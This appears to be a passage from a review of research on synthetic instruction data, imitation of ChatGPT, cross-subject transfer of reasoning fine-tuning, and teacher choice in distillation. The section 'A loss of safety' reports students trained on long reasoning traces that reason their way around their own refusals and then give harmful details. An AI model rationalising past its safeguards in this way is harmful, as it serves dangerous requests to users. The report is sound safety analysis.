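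Gudibande and colleagues trained the base models GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. They varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, made one pass over the data in each run, and computed the loss only on ChatGPT's responses.

The students initially looked impressive. About 70 paid online workers compared their answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The prompts excluded coding, which the workers could not judge reliably. Adding more imitation data soon stopped raising the ratings, but using a larger base model continued to raise them. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

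However, the models' benchmark scores stayed flat or fell as Gudibande and colleagues trained them on more ShareGPT-Mix data. This held for MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, which asks short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 17 to 10 and the larger one from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

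"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" attributes the mismatch between workers' ratings and benchmark scores to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time before the imitation training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT was a list 83% of the time. In one printed example, the question is how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. The trained model gives a confident, well-organized list of differences, like ChatGPT's, but its content is wrong. A worker who doesn't know the subject could easily prefer such an answer.

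A much smaller dataset did raise scores on Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000. Training on these raised the smaller LLaMA's score from 17 to 22 and the larger one's from 20 to 27, which cut the larger model's gap to ChatGPT from 11 points to 4. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one behaviour is far more feasible than copying ChatGPT as a whole.

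This dataset is task-specific under the middle reading of that term, since ChatGPT wrote it from the benchmark's own examples. Its 6,000 questions about singers and sports teams are unlikely to have supplied many of the facts in the test. They more likely taught the model to give a short answer of the expected kind. Gudibande and colleagues scored Natural Questions by exact match, so an answer in ChatGPT's conversational style could count as wrong even when it contained the right name. They suspect that tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks caused the declines.

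They acknowledge that exposure to the benchmarks may have inflated ChatGPT's scores, and that reinforcement learning or better ways of collecting data might have worked better. More broadly, they think a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it gained in pretraining.

### A stronger result from 2025

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) report the closest later counterpart to GLAN's result, and probably the strongest, in *NaturalReasoning*. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to find web documents with sophisticated reasoning, write a new question based on each, and write the answers used for training. The 2.8 million questions cover mathematics, physics, computer science, economics, law and other subjects.

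Yuan and colleagues trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B separately on this dataset, WebInstruct and OpenMathInstruct-2, using several dataset sizes and the same settings. OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mathematics problems that a model generated from GSM8K and MATH. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on 500,000 and on 2.8 million questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU.

| Training data | MATH, 500,000 | MATH, 2.8 million | GPQA, 500,000 | GPQA, 2.8 million | MMLU-Pro, 500,000 | MMLU-Pro, 2.8 million |
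|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 50.8 | 59.3 | 25.6 | 26.5 | 32.2 | 32.0 |
| WebInstruct | 9.6 | 14.5 | 29.0 | 26.1 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| NaturalReasoning | 45.2 | 55.6 | 26.6 | 30.1 | 43.5 | 46.7 |

The comparison with OpenMathInstruct-2 resembles the one between GLAN and WizardMath, but uses equal amounts of data. Training on data built from the benchmark gave a MATH score 3.7 points higher at the largest size. On MMLU-Pro, the broad data led by 14.7 points, far more than chance would produce on a test of 12,000 questions. The GPQA differences are less reliable because a score on 448 questions has a standard error of about two points.

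Yuan and colleagues built no questions from benchmark examples. They also removed questions that shared 13-word sequences with MATH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro or MMLU's science subjects, which made up 0.026% of the data. Subject to the usual limits of such filters, the result meets the weakest and middle readings of "without task-specific training data" about as well as GLAN does. It doesn't meet the strictest reading, because some of the documents came from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages.

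Yuan and colleagues reached a surprisingly low 14.5% on MATH with WebInstruct. Yue and colleagues had reached 35.8% with it on Llama-3 8B, a slightly older base model. Yue and colleagues used 10 million pairs and a prompt with four worked examples, while Yuan and colleagues used at most 2.8 million pairs and no examples. The lower score is even below the 21.3% that Yue and colleagues list for Llama-3 8B before any fine-tuning. Some of the gap must come from the amount of data, but the prompt probably accounts for much of it. Comparing gains across papers is therefore risky, even when they use the same dataset and benchmark.

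### What could reconcile the studies

The results of GLAN and the ChatGPT imitation study conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The studies share only two benchmarks, MMLU and HumanEval. They roughly agree on MMLU, where GLAN's overall gain was 0.6 points, but clearly disagree on HumanEval, where GLAN gained 21 points and the imitation models gained nothing. Gudibande and colleagues did not report results on GSM8K, MATH or ARC, where GLAN gained most, and Li and colleagues did not report any on Natural Questions.

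The amount of data is an obvious difference. Li and colleagues give GLAN's size in pairs, not tokens, but WebInstruct has the same number of pairs and about 5 billion tokens. If GLAN's pairs are about as long, it has over 30 times as much text as the largest ShareGPT-Mix set. GLAN's student was also trained for three epochs instead of one.

Several studies have varied little besides the amount of data. Gudibande and colleagues found no benefit from adding more, up to 150 million tokens. Yue and colleagues found that scores on MATH, ARC-Challenge and a test of university-level theorems rose as the training set grew from 1 million to 10 million pairs. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained students on the *NaturalReasoning* questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning traces. The students kept improving from 1,000 to 500,000 examples, even when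 the examples were selected at random, but these students had already been instruction-tuned. Li and colleagues' 2024 preprint reports results for GLAN at only one dataset size and with one base model.

More data doesn't improve scores on every benchmark, however. In OpenMathInstruct-2, increasing the training set from 500,000 to 2.8 million questions raised the MATH score by 8.4 points but didn't raise the MMLU-Pro score. If ShareGPT-Mix contained little that prepares a model for MMLU, training on 30 times as much of it might not have changed the MMLU result.

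A weak base model could also explain the imitation study's failure. Mistral 7B was considerably stronger than LLaMA, and Gudibande and colleagues see the base model as the main constraint. But a better base model raises the final score without necessarily raising the gain from fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues trained four base models on WebInstruct, with small differences in learning rate. The average gain was 14.0 points for Mistral 7B (the weakest of the four), 8.8 for Llama-3 8B, 6.5 for the larger Mixtral and 5.8 for Yi-34B. LLaMA was weaker than all four, so the trend may not extend to it. Still, in Li and colleagues' table, the 7-billion-parameter Orca 2 scored 53.9% on MMLU, compared with 45.9% for its base, LLaMA 2. Orca 2's training data included benchmark training sets, but the result shows that a fairly weak base model can gain on MMLU from fine-tuning.

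Gudibande and colleagues also report a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻³, almost 700 times GLAN's peak of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Updates that large could damage what a base model learned in pretraining, which might explain some of the falling scores. They do not discuss the learning rate as a possible confounder or report any run with a lower one.

The most important difference between GLAN and ShareGPT-Mix is probably how well they cover exam-like problems. GLAN consists of homework questions, while ShareGPT-Mix consists of whatever people asked ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues similarly conclude that imitation helps on tasks that are heavily represented in the training data. The HumanEval results don't fit this explanation very well, because a sixth of the ShareGPT-Mix requests concerned coding. Perhaps those users mostly wanted help with existing programs, which would be poor practice for writing a short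 function from a description.

Yuan and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of coverage by holding the base model and the number of questions fixed. But the datasets also differ in the length and difficulty of their questions and in the teacher model. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters wrote the answers in OpenMathInstruct-2, while one with 70 billion wrote those in *NaturalReasoning*.

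The effect of worked steps is just as hard to isolate. ChatGPT also tends to write them, but requests for a poem or an email don't call for them, so ShareGPT-Mix probably contains far fewer than GLAN. Yue and colleagues compared their pairs before and after refinement, which added missing steps but also removed clutter and corrected formatting. Li, Emad and colleagues trained student models on DeepSeek-R1's final answers without the long trace before them, but those answers can still contain a short explanation, and the students could already write steps.

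Researchers have varied the amount of data and, with minor differences in other settings, the base model. No published experiment seems to have changed only the share of exam-like problems in a broad dataset written by a teacher model, or only the worked steps in its answers. Those two experiments would be most directly relevant to explaining GLAN's gains in mathematics.

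## When reasoning examples in one subject improve another

GLAN covers so many subjects that a gain in any one of them may come from practice in that subject. Researchers can remove most of this practice by training a student model on one subject, such as mathematics, and testing it on another, such as programming. This design nearly meets the strictest reading of "without task-specific training data", but it doesn't rule out elicitation, since a habit of writing out steps can carry over from mathematics to any subject.

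Two studies from 2025 suggested that SFT transfers poorly. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model writes its own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The title states their conclusion, which they drew from synthetic tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, by Huan, Li and colleagues, found that SFT on mathematics did little to improve performance in other subjects. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that these results are partly due to how the experiments were designed. They point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces, and that Huan and colleagues trained for relatively few epochs, or passes through the data.

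### Mathematics training that improved coding and science

Ren and colleagues took 20,480 mathematics problems from the public collection OpenR1-Math. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote several responses to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. The researchers kept one correct response per problem, with a long reasoning trace followed by a shorter step-by-step solution. They then trained several base models on these responses, normally for eight epochs of 80 updates each. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, in percent. The one-epoch scores come from a separate, shorter run.

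| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | One epoch | Eight epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 77.8 | 90.5 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.7 | 44.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 37.5 | 42.2 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.1 | 44.6 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 61.8 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 64.2 | 54.3 | 68.9 |

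AIME is an American competition with 30 problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA. Elsewhere, Ren and colleagues give the base model's GPQA-Diamond score as 41.8%, so small differences on this test mean little.

The one-epoch results resembled the earlier finding of weak transfer. Mathematics scores improved a lot, GPQA-Diamond barely changed, and IFEval fell by ten points. At one-fifth the learning rate, a single epoch left even the LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro scores below the base model's. After eight epochs at the normal rate, every score in the table was above the base model's, by 17.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 19.2 on GPQA-Diamond.

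The scores fell at first and then rose. After 20 updates, LiveCodeBench had dropped to 14.8% and MMLU-Pro to 37.8%. LiveCodeBench was back at its starting level after 40 updates. IFEval was still slightly below its starting level after two epochs but above it after four. Ren and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and saw the same dip and recovery each time.

The early student had apparently learned to start long traces but not to finish them. Its MMLU-Pro responses grew from about 900 tokens to 27,200 in those first 20 updates, close to the limit of 32,768, so many probably ran out of room before reaching an answer. By the end of training they averaged 4,100 tokens. Some of the dip therefore comes from unfinished responses, and a researcher who stopped training after those 20 updates could easily mistake it for a loss of knowledge.

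Repetition mattered more than the number of different problems. In two runs with equal numbers of updates and equal batch sizes, one student trained on about 2,500 problems eight times and another trained on all 20,480 once. The first scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 51.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 46.8% and 45.4% for the second. A strong base model seems able to improve substantially in other subjects without millions of examples, provided that it trains on the same traces often enough.

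Ren and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction, by training a student on programming. They kept the same base model and training schedule but used 20,480 programming examples from OpenThoughts3, a public collection of reasoning data, with traces by QwQ-32B, another Qwen model. This student scored 66.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 55.1% for the mathematics student, so training on programming helped with programming. But it also reached 60.3% on AIME 2024 and 62.5% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 66.0% and 63.3% for the mathematics student.

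Programming data produced almost 90% of the AIME gain that mathematics data produced. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning examples help outside their own subject. It is a little less convincing as evidence of learning, because programming solutions can't teach much of the geometry or number theory that AIME requires. The base model must have known most of it already. Training may have given the student a better way to use that knowledge, or only made it use the knowledge more reliably.

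Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL, which is claimed to generalize better. They trained the same base model on the same problems for the same number of updates with GRPO, an RL method that samples several answers to each problem and favours those with higher rewards. The better of two RL runs scored 44.0% on LiveCodeBench and 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond, well below the SFT student. This doesn't settle which method generalizes better, since the SFT student could copy a stronger model's solutions, while the RL student was told little more than whether its own answers were correct. Ren and colleagues add that they didn't match total computation and that RL results depend on reward design.

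### How much the traces add

The training prompt contained instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and the test prompts for GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro contain nearly the same instructions. Part of the gain on those tests could therefore come from the model learning the expected answer format, which it would learn from any set of boxed mathematics answers.

As a control, Ren and colleagues deleted the long traces and kept the problems, the shorter step-by-step solutions and the answers. They also trained on two other datasets. One pairs the same problems with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, which are short and sometimes skip steps. The other contains 20,000 rounds of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, with long traces from Qwen3-32B. For example, a player given 4, 7 and 20 can reach 48 with 4 × 7 + 20. All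 scores are for Qwen3-14B-Base.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics without traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

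On LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond, most of the improvement required the traces. The student gained 17.6 and 19.2 points with them, but only 2.8 and 4.2 without them. On MMLU-Pro, the student gained 12.6 points with traces and 7.3 without, so more than half of that gain could have come from ordinary worked solutions and a familiar answer format. MMLU-Pro also includes mathematics questions, so it isn't purely a test of other subjects.

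When trained on the same problems with NuminaMath's solutions, the student lost 17 points in programming and didn't improve in mathematics. Earlier researchers often used this collection to study how SFT generalizes, so some of their negative findings may reflect poor solutions. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to data quality, which is plausible, but the two sets of solutions also differ in style and in whether a person or a model wrote them.

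Countdown gives the student the least practice in the tested subjects. The game requires only elementary arithmetic and contains no programming or science, but the student still gained 6.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 8.9 on GPQA-Diamond. It also did much better on AIME than the student trained on real mathematics problems without traces. It did worse on MMLU-Pro, where subject knowledge presumably matters more, and lost a few points on IFEval.

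### Weaker base models gain less

The results for weaker base models are less encouraging, especially when compared with the control without traces. The next table gives scores in percent after eight epochs of training on the mathematics problems. InternLM2.5 is larger than Qwen3-14B-Base, with 20 billion parameters, but starts well behind it on every reasoning test in the study.

| Base model | LiveCodeBench, base | Without traces | With traces | GPQA-Diamond, base | Without traces | With traces |
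|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.1 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 14.3 | 27.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 20.6 | 22.0 | 24.4 | 14.6 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.1 | 31.8 | 31.0 | 39.7 | 45.1 | 48.5 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 17.6 | 17.9 | 26.0 | 20.9 | 35.7 | 41.4 |

Three of these base models scored below chance on GPQA-Diamond, so they must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. Training without traces corrected much of this. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to 38.2%, and adding the traces brought no further gain. If we compared only this model's scores before and after training with traces, we would see 23 points of apparent transfer from mathematics to science, when the model might mainly have learned to finish its answers and put them in a box.

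The long traces harmed the smallest model. After training, its LiveCodeBench responses averaged 28,900 tokens, close to the limit. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the limit. Ren and colleagues conclude that weak models imitate the style of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully. They describe this model's gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks, although their results show a rise from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro. Even there, the model scored higher without traces, at 35.6%.

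The choice of teacher matters as well as the base model. When Ren and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's responses with DeepSeek-R1's responses to the same problems, the 8-billion-parameter student's LiveCodeBench score rose from 31.0% to 42.1%. They call the differences between these two teachers modest, which seems to understate them. For the 14-billion-parameter student, DeepSeek-R1's responses gave a slightly higher LiveCodeBench score but an MMLU-Pro score nearly 11 points lower.

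Two other base models also gained a lot in other subjects. On LiveCodeBench, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B rose from 7.8% to 43.8%, and Google's Gemma3-27B rose from 4.7% to 21.5%. So the effect isn't limited to Qwen, which matters because some Qwen base models may have memorized public test items. But Ren and colleagues report no control without reasoning traces for either model. Gemma's MMLU-Pro score rose from 15.5% to 56.9% in the first 20 updates, and better reasoning is very unlikely to explain the whole gain in so few updates.

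### Checking, backtracking or longer answers

Ren and colleagues think the transfer comes from learning procedures. In a Countdown trace, the solver tries a combination, goes back when it fails, tries another, and checks the result. A student could use the same routine on a programming problem if it already has enough programming knowledge. The competing explanation is that the student writes longer answers and benefits only from the extra computation.

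Longer responses alone can't explain the gains. Halfway through the first epoch, the 14-billion-parameter student wrote 22,100 tokens per LiveCodeBench problem and solved 37.4% of the problems, no more than the base model. At the end of training, it wrote 12,500 tokens per problem and solved 55.1%. But its final responses were about 16 times as long as the base model's, so the extra length may well be necessary.

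To look for the procedures themselves, Ren and colleagues counted words such as "check" and "verify" as signs of checking, and "wait" and "mistake" as signs of backtracking. Per 1,000 tokens, the final student's correct LiveCodeBench responses had 6.7 signs of checking and 8.2 of backtracking, compared with 4.0 and 10.4 in its incorrect ones. This fits the idea that useful checking had replaced aimless searching, but it is weak evidence. The count includes cases where the student writes "wait" and carries on as before, and the correct responses may be tidier because the problems were easier.

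They also compared how well the largest and smallest Qwen3 students predicted the teacher's tokens in 11 long training responses. The larger student's advantage was greatest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the teacher draws a conclusion or changes course. The smaller student was better at local calculations than at these turning points. This is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with the endless checking of 17, 53 and 71.

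A study that altered the traces gives firmer evidence about what in them is useful. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected about 500,000 mathematics problems and had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, solve each one. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained four student models on each set. All four students averaged higher across five mathematics benchmarks when trained on the gpt-oss-120b traces, by about five points for three of them and 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B. This is surprising because the DeepSeek-R1 traces gave a much lower training loss, meaning they were easier to predict.

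Li, Xi and colleagues used a language model to label each step in the traces as proposing an idea, deducing something from the current one, verifying or backtracking. Proposals made up 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to propose another idea before working out the first. The student models learned to do the same and sometimes returned to ideas they had already rejected.

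To test whether frequent branching caused the gap, they filtered the DeepSeek-R1 data by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Keeping the half of the traces with the lowest share raised the Qwen3-8B student's average score from 57.4% to 59.6%, while keeping the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest 20% of traces instead lowered the score to 54.5%, so the long traces helped the student and frequent branching hurt it.

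The two studies are compatible, although one recommends traces full of exploration and the other recommends less of it, because abandoning a failed attempt is different from listing five ideas and pursuing none. But the main tests used by Li, Xi and colleagues are all in mathematics, so they show which traces teach mathematics well, not whether the benefits transfer to other subjects. Neither study removed only the checking or backtracking steps and then measured performance in a different subject, which would be the most direct test of the claim about procedures.

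### A loss of safety

The mathematics data also changed how students responded to harmful requests, although it contained none. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each response fully complied. Qwen3-14B-Base complied with 20.0% of the requests, compared with 23.3% for the student trained without traces and 53.7% for the student trained with them.

The base model often refused briefly. The student trained with traces tended to begin with a warning, reason that the request might be for educational purposes and then provide the harmful details. A word-based detector found this self-persuasion in 67.3% of that student's responses, compared with 31.0% for the student trained without traces and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on long traces makes the student more persistent, and that it works around its own tendency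 to refuse as it would any other obstacle.

The detector can't confirm that mechanism, but the comparison is good evidence that the traces caused most of the change, because the problems and final solutions were identical. A general improvement in writing doesn't explain the change, since the student trained without traces received higher ratings for the quality of its ordinary answers and remained nearly as cautious as the base model. If the explanation is right, the loss of safety is itself a case of transfer, and a developer who tested only mathematics and coding would miss it.

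### Distillation on the student's own answers

*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result with a different training method, on-policy distillation. In SFT, the student trains on the teacher's text, but when it later answers a question it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation therefore trains the student on answers it writes itself. At every position in an answer, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's.

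For a problem x and an answer y written by the student, the training minimizes the average over problems and answers of

Σₜ D(pₜ ‖ qₜ), where D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Here pₜ and qₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the token at position t, given the problem and everything the student has written so far, and a runs over all possible tokens. D is the reverse KL divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a very low one. The objective does not directly reward correct answers. Suppose that after "4 × 2 =" the teacher gives "8" a probability of 97% and "6" the other 3%. A student that gives them 60% and 40% has a divergence of about 0.75 (with natural logarithms), and one that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.05.

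Wang, Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to teach Qwen3-8B on one of three mathematics datasets at a time: GSM8K, MATH or a set of competition problems called DAPO. Their starting model, which they call a base model, is the released version of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched on, so it had already received extensive training in reasoning. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the students reached 99.34% of the teacher's average score. On AIME and AMC, two harder competitions, their average was 2.96 percentage points lower than before the training, a relative drop of 3.73%. The teacher generally scored higher than the starting model on these tests too, so the drop wasn't simply due to a weak teacher.

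A loss of three points on tests this small isn't much, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues chose the tests in a way that made a loss more likely. They had also trained three specialist models with RL, one on each dataset, and they counted a benchmark as within the trained range only if all three kept more than 97% of the starting model's score on it. On each test outside the range, at least one specialist had therefore already lost 3% or more of that score. It's also odd to count AIME as outside the range for a student trained on competition problems.

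A smaller experiment from the same study avoids this problem by controlling difficulty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems that take 2 to 10 operations. They used RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations to turn one copy into a teacher, then distilled it into another copy using problems of the same length. On those problems, the student gained 93–96% as much as the teacher had. On problems with 15 to 17 operations, longer than any used in training, it gained only 76–86% as much.

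Training in one subject could also lower scores in another. When the RL specialists taught Qwen3-8B mathematics, the students mostly scored below the starting model on coding benchmarks. In another experiment, a student learned coding from one teacher and the use of long documents from a second. It improved in both, but its score on questions about long pieces of code stayed at 44%, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%.

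Wang, Zhou and colleagues removed the loss in harder mathematics by replacing 10% of the GSM8K problems with problems from OpenR1-Math, the collection that Ren and colleagues used. They kept the 32-billion-parameter teacher, and the student then beat the starting model on all five mathematics benchmarks. But for AIME they reported pass@8, whereas the loss had appeared in the average score over eight attempts. The added problems also include difficult ones, so the student had trained on problems closer to those in the harder tests. The result therefore shows that a small share of relevant problems can help a lot, but it isn't evidence of transfer.

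Coding prompts also helped. Wang, Zhou and colleagues added some while training a student on GSM8K with an RL specialist as its teacher. For the coding prompts, they used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher so that the student would keep its old behaviour. The student's average score on AIME 2025 rose by 6.67 points, equivalent to two of the test's 30 problems, and ended slightly above the starting model's.

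The disagreement with Ren and colleagues probably comes more from the students' starting ability than from the training method. Qwen3-14B-Base solved 14.7% of AIME 2024 and could gain a lot from almost any good reasoning data. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode already averaged about 79% on the harder competitions, so narrow training could easily make it worse. GLAN's student was also a base model, so the larger gains better indicate what such a model can get from reasoning data in another subject. A developer improving a model that already reasons well should expect smaller gains and check for losses in subjects left out of the training data.

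## Whether the teacher has to be stronger

GLAN's teachers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, were much stronger than its student, so the student may have gained from their greater knowledge. Researchers can test this by changing the teacher. If a student gains as much from its own text or a weaker model's, the gain didn't come from knowledge that only a stronger model has. If a stronger teacher produces better students, it could be because it knows more, makes fewer mistakes or explains its steps more clearly.

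### Text written without a prompt

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this check by giving each source model only the marker that begins every text and letting it write up to 1,024 tokens about anything. Unlike Magpie, this produces plain text rather than requests. They collected 5 million tokens from each of four models and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters, separately on each collection for 40 epochs.

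The student's own text helped it most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable than Qwen2.5-7B but was trained differently, helped less. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B helped least and often lowered scores. The ranking was clearest in reasoning and coding.

Training the student on its own text improved its scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of how everyday descriptions continue, and the gains lasted. The student trained on three sets of its own text. With the most varied set, sampled at a temperature of 1.25, its GSM8K score jumped early, then fell back towards its starting level. The two less varied sets gave smaller, steadier gains on GSM8K. An equal amount of ordinary text from a public collection left the GSM8K score flat or lower and steadily reduced the HumanEval score, so further training on just any text doesn't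 explain the gains.

A model can't learn new facts from text it wrote itself. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the training brought out abilities the student already had. They rule out similarity to GSM8K questions as a simpler explanation, because the less similar part of the student's text produced almost the same gain as the more similar part. Predictability didn't explain the ranking either. At the highest temperature, the student's average loss per token was 9.10 on its own text and 9.01 on LLaMA's, but only its own text improved its reasoning scores.

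Those losses are high. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, the student assigned a typical token a probability of about 1 in 9,000, so much of this text must have been close to gibberish. Such text seems unlikely to teach arithmetic, which fits the idea that the ability was already there. But an experiment that uses such text is a poor model of training on homework answers.

Another experiment used Pythia, a family of models with documented pretraining data. After training on text it had generated, the 6.9-billion-parameter model gained about 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge. In a test that excluded code, the number of memorized passages it could complete word for word fell from about 540 to 34, so better recall of memorized text is unlikely to explain the gain.

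The main student models were tiny, and the results don't hold for every base model. The same procedure gave LLaMA-3.2-1B no improvement on GSM8K or MATH and lowered its HumanEval score. Qwen's text helped the LLaMA student no more than LLaMA's own text did, so Qwen's text wasn't better for every student. Alemohammad and colleagues generated LLaMA's text at several temperatures but Qwen3-8B's at only one, so Qwen3-8B might have ranked differently at another temperature.

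The ranking probably doesn't apply to instruction data. GLAN trained Mistral 7B on text from OpenAI's models, which belong to a different family, and the model gained 37 points on GSM8K. A shared origin seems to matter much less when the data consists of worked answers.

### Different answers to the same requests

Researchers can isolate the teacher's effect on instruction data by keeping the requests fixed and changing only the model that answers them. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with 250,333 English requests that people had sent to chatbots. One set of answers came from Olmo-3-7B after instruction tuning, and the other came from the same model after further preference training and reinforcement learning.

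The later, more fully trained teacher produced much better students. On WildBench, where GPT-4o grades answers to 1,024 real user requests, a student based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.96 with the later teacher and 32.57 with the earlier one. These scores correspond to average ratings of about 7.4 and 6.6 out of 10. A student based on Qwen3-8B scored 55.17 and 39.84, respectively. The teachers were the same size and had the same pretraining, so the later one is unlikely to have known many more facts. It had probably learned to give better answers with the knowledge it had.

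A larger teacher, by contrast, brought no clear benefit. Ichinose and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B as teachers to answer the requests. On WildBench, the Llama student scored 43.95 with the smaller teacher and 42.32 with the larger one, while the Qwen student scored 60.23 and 57.32. A Gemma student did about equally well with either. The Llama student also did better with the later Olmo teacher, which has 7 billion parameters, than with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

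Their main method goes further and tries to remove the teacher's pretrained knowledge from its answers. At each position, it picks the token v with the highest value of

log p_chat(v) − log p_base(v)

Here p_chat is the probability under the chat model and p_base is the probability under its base version. The method favours tokens that became more likely during post-training, and considers only those with a reasonably high p_chat. Answers generated this way raised the WildBench score for all nine teacher-student pairs compared with the teachers' ordinary answers, for example from 43.95 to 48.34 for the Llama student of Qwen3-8B. If teachers mainly passed on pretrained knowledge, suppressing it should have made the students worse.

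But WildBench measures whether a grader likes an answer, and the workers in Gudibande and colleagues' imitation study often liked answers that were wrong. When GPT-5.5 graded answers to 300 of the questions, the benefit of the new method shrank to between zero and about two points, though that check didn't include the Olmo students. The Olmo comparison is therefore good evidence that the teacher matters for chat quality, but it doesn't show that a better-trained teacher raises scores in mathematics or on exams.

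Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, used both objective tests and tests of instruction following. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B directly on Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,000 requests and responses. They also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same dataset and used it as a teacher. The table shows average scores over BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval and another test of instruction following.

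| Model and training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter teacher | 66.41 |
| Student trained on the dataset's own responses | 51.57 |
| Student trained on the teacher's token probabilities | 51.52 |
| Student trained on the teacher's written responses | 50.53 |

The teacher was 15 points better than the student but taught it nothing beyond what the dataset already had. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a different teacher with the same number of parameters, improved the student by about 4 points. Its developers had trained it on much more varied instruction data and with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues conclude that a teacher helps when it contributes something missing from the training data. That is plausible, but the student gained those 4 points by training on the teacher's token probabilities, partly for answers the student wrote itself, as in on-policy distillation. A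 developer who has only the teacher's text might gain less.

The original 70-billion-parameter teacher did help when data was scarce. With 10,000 examples, its token probabilities raised the average score by 0.6 points for a 1-billion-parameter student, 2.4 for a 3-billion one and 2.1 for the 8-billion one. Liu and colleagues mention gains of up to 5 points, but their detailed averages don't show gains that large. GLAN has 10 million examples, so this advantage probably doesn't explain much of its gain.

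### Strong teachers and small students

In mathematics, the strongest available teacher can be a poor choice for a small student. In *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer the same 10,000 math problems and trained small students on different selections of the answers. The strongest teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning traces. The table gives GSM8K scores in percent.

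| Student | DeepSeek-R1 | Strongest teacher in the student's family | One teacher chosen to suit the student | A teacher chosen for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.4 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 38.3 |
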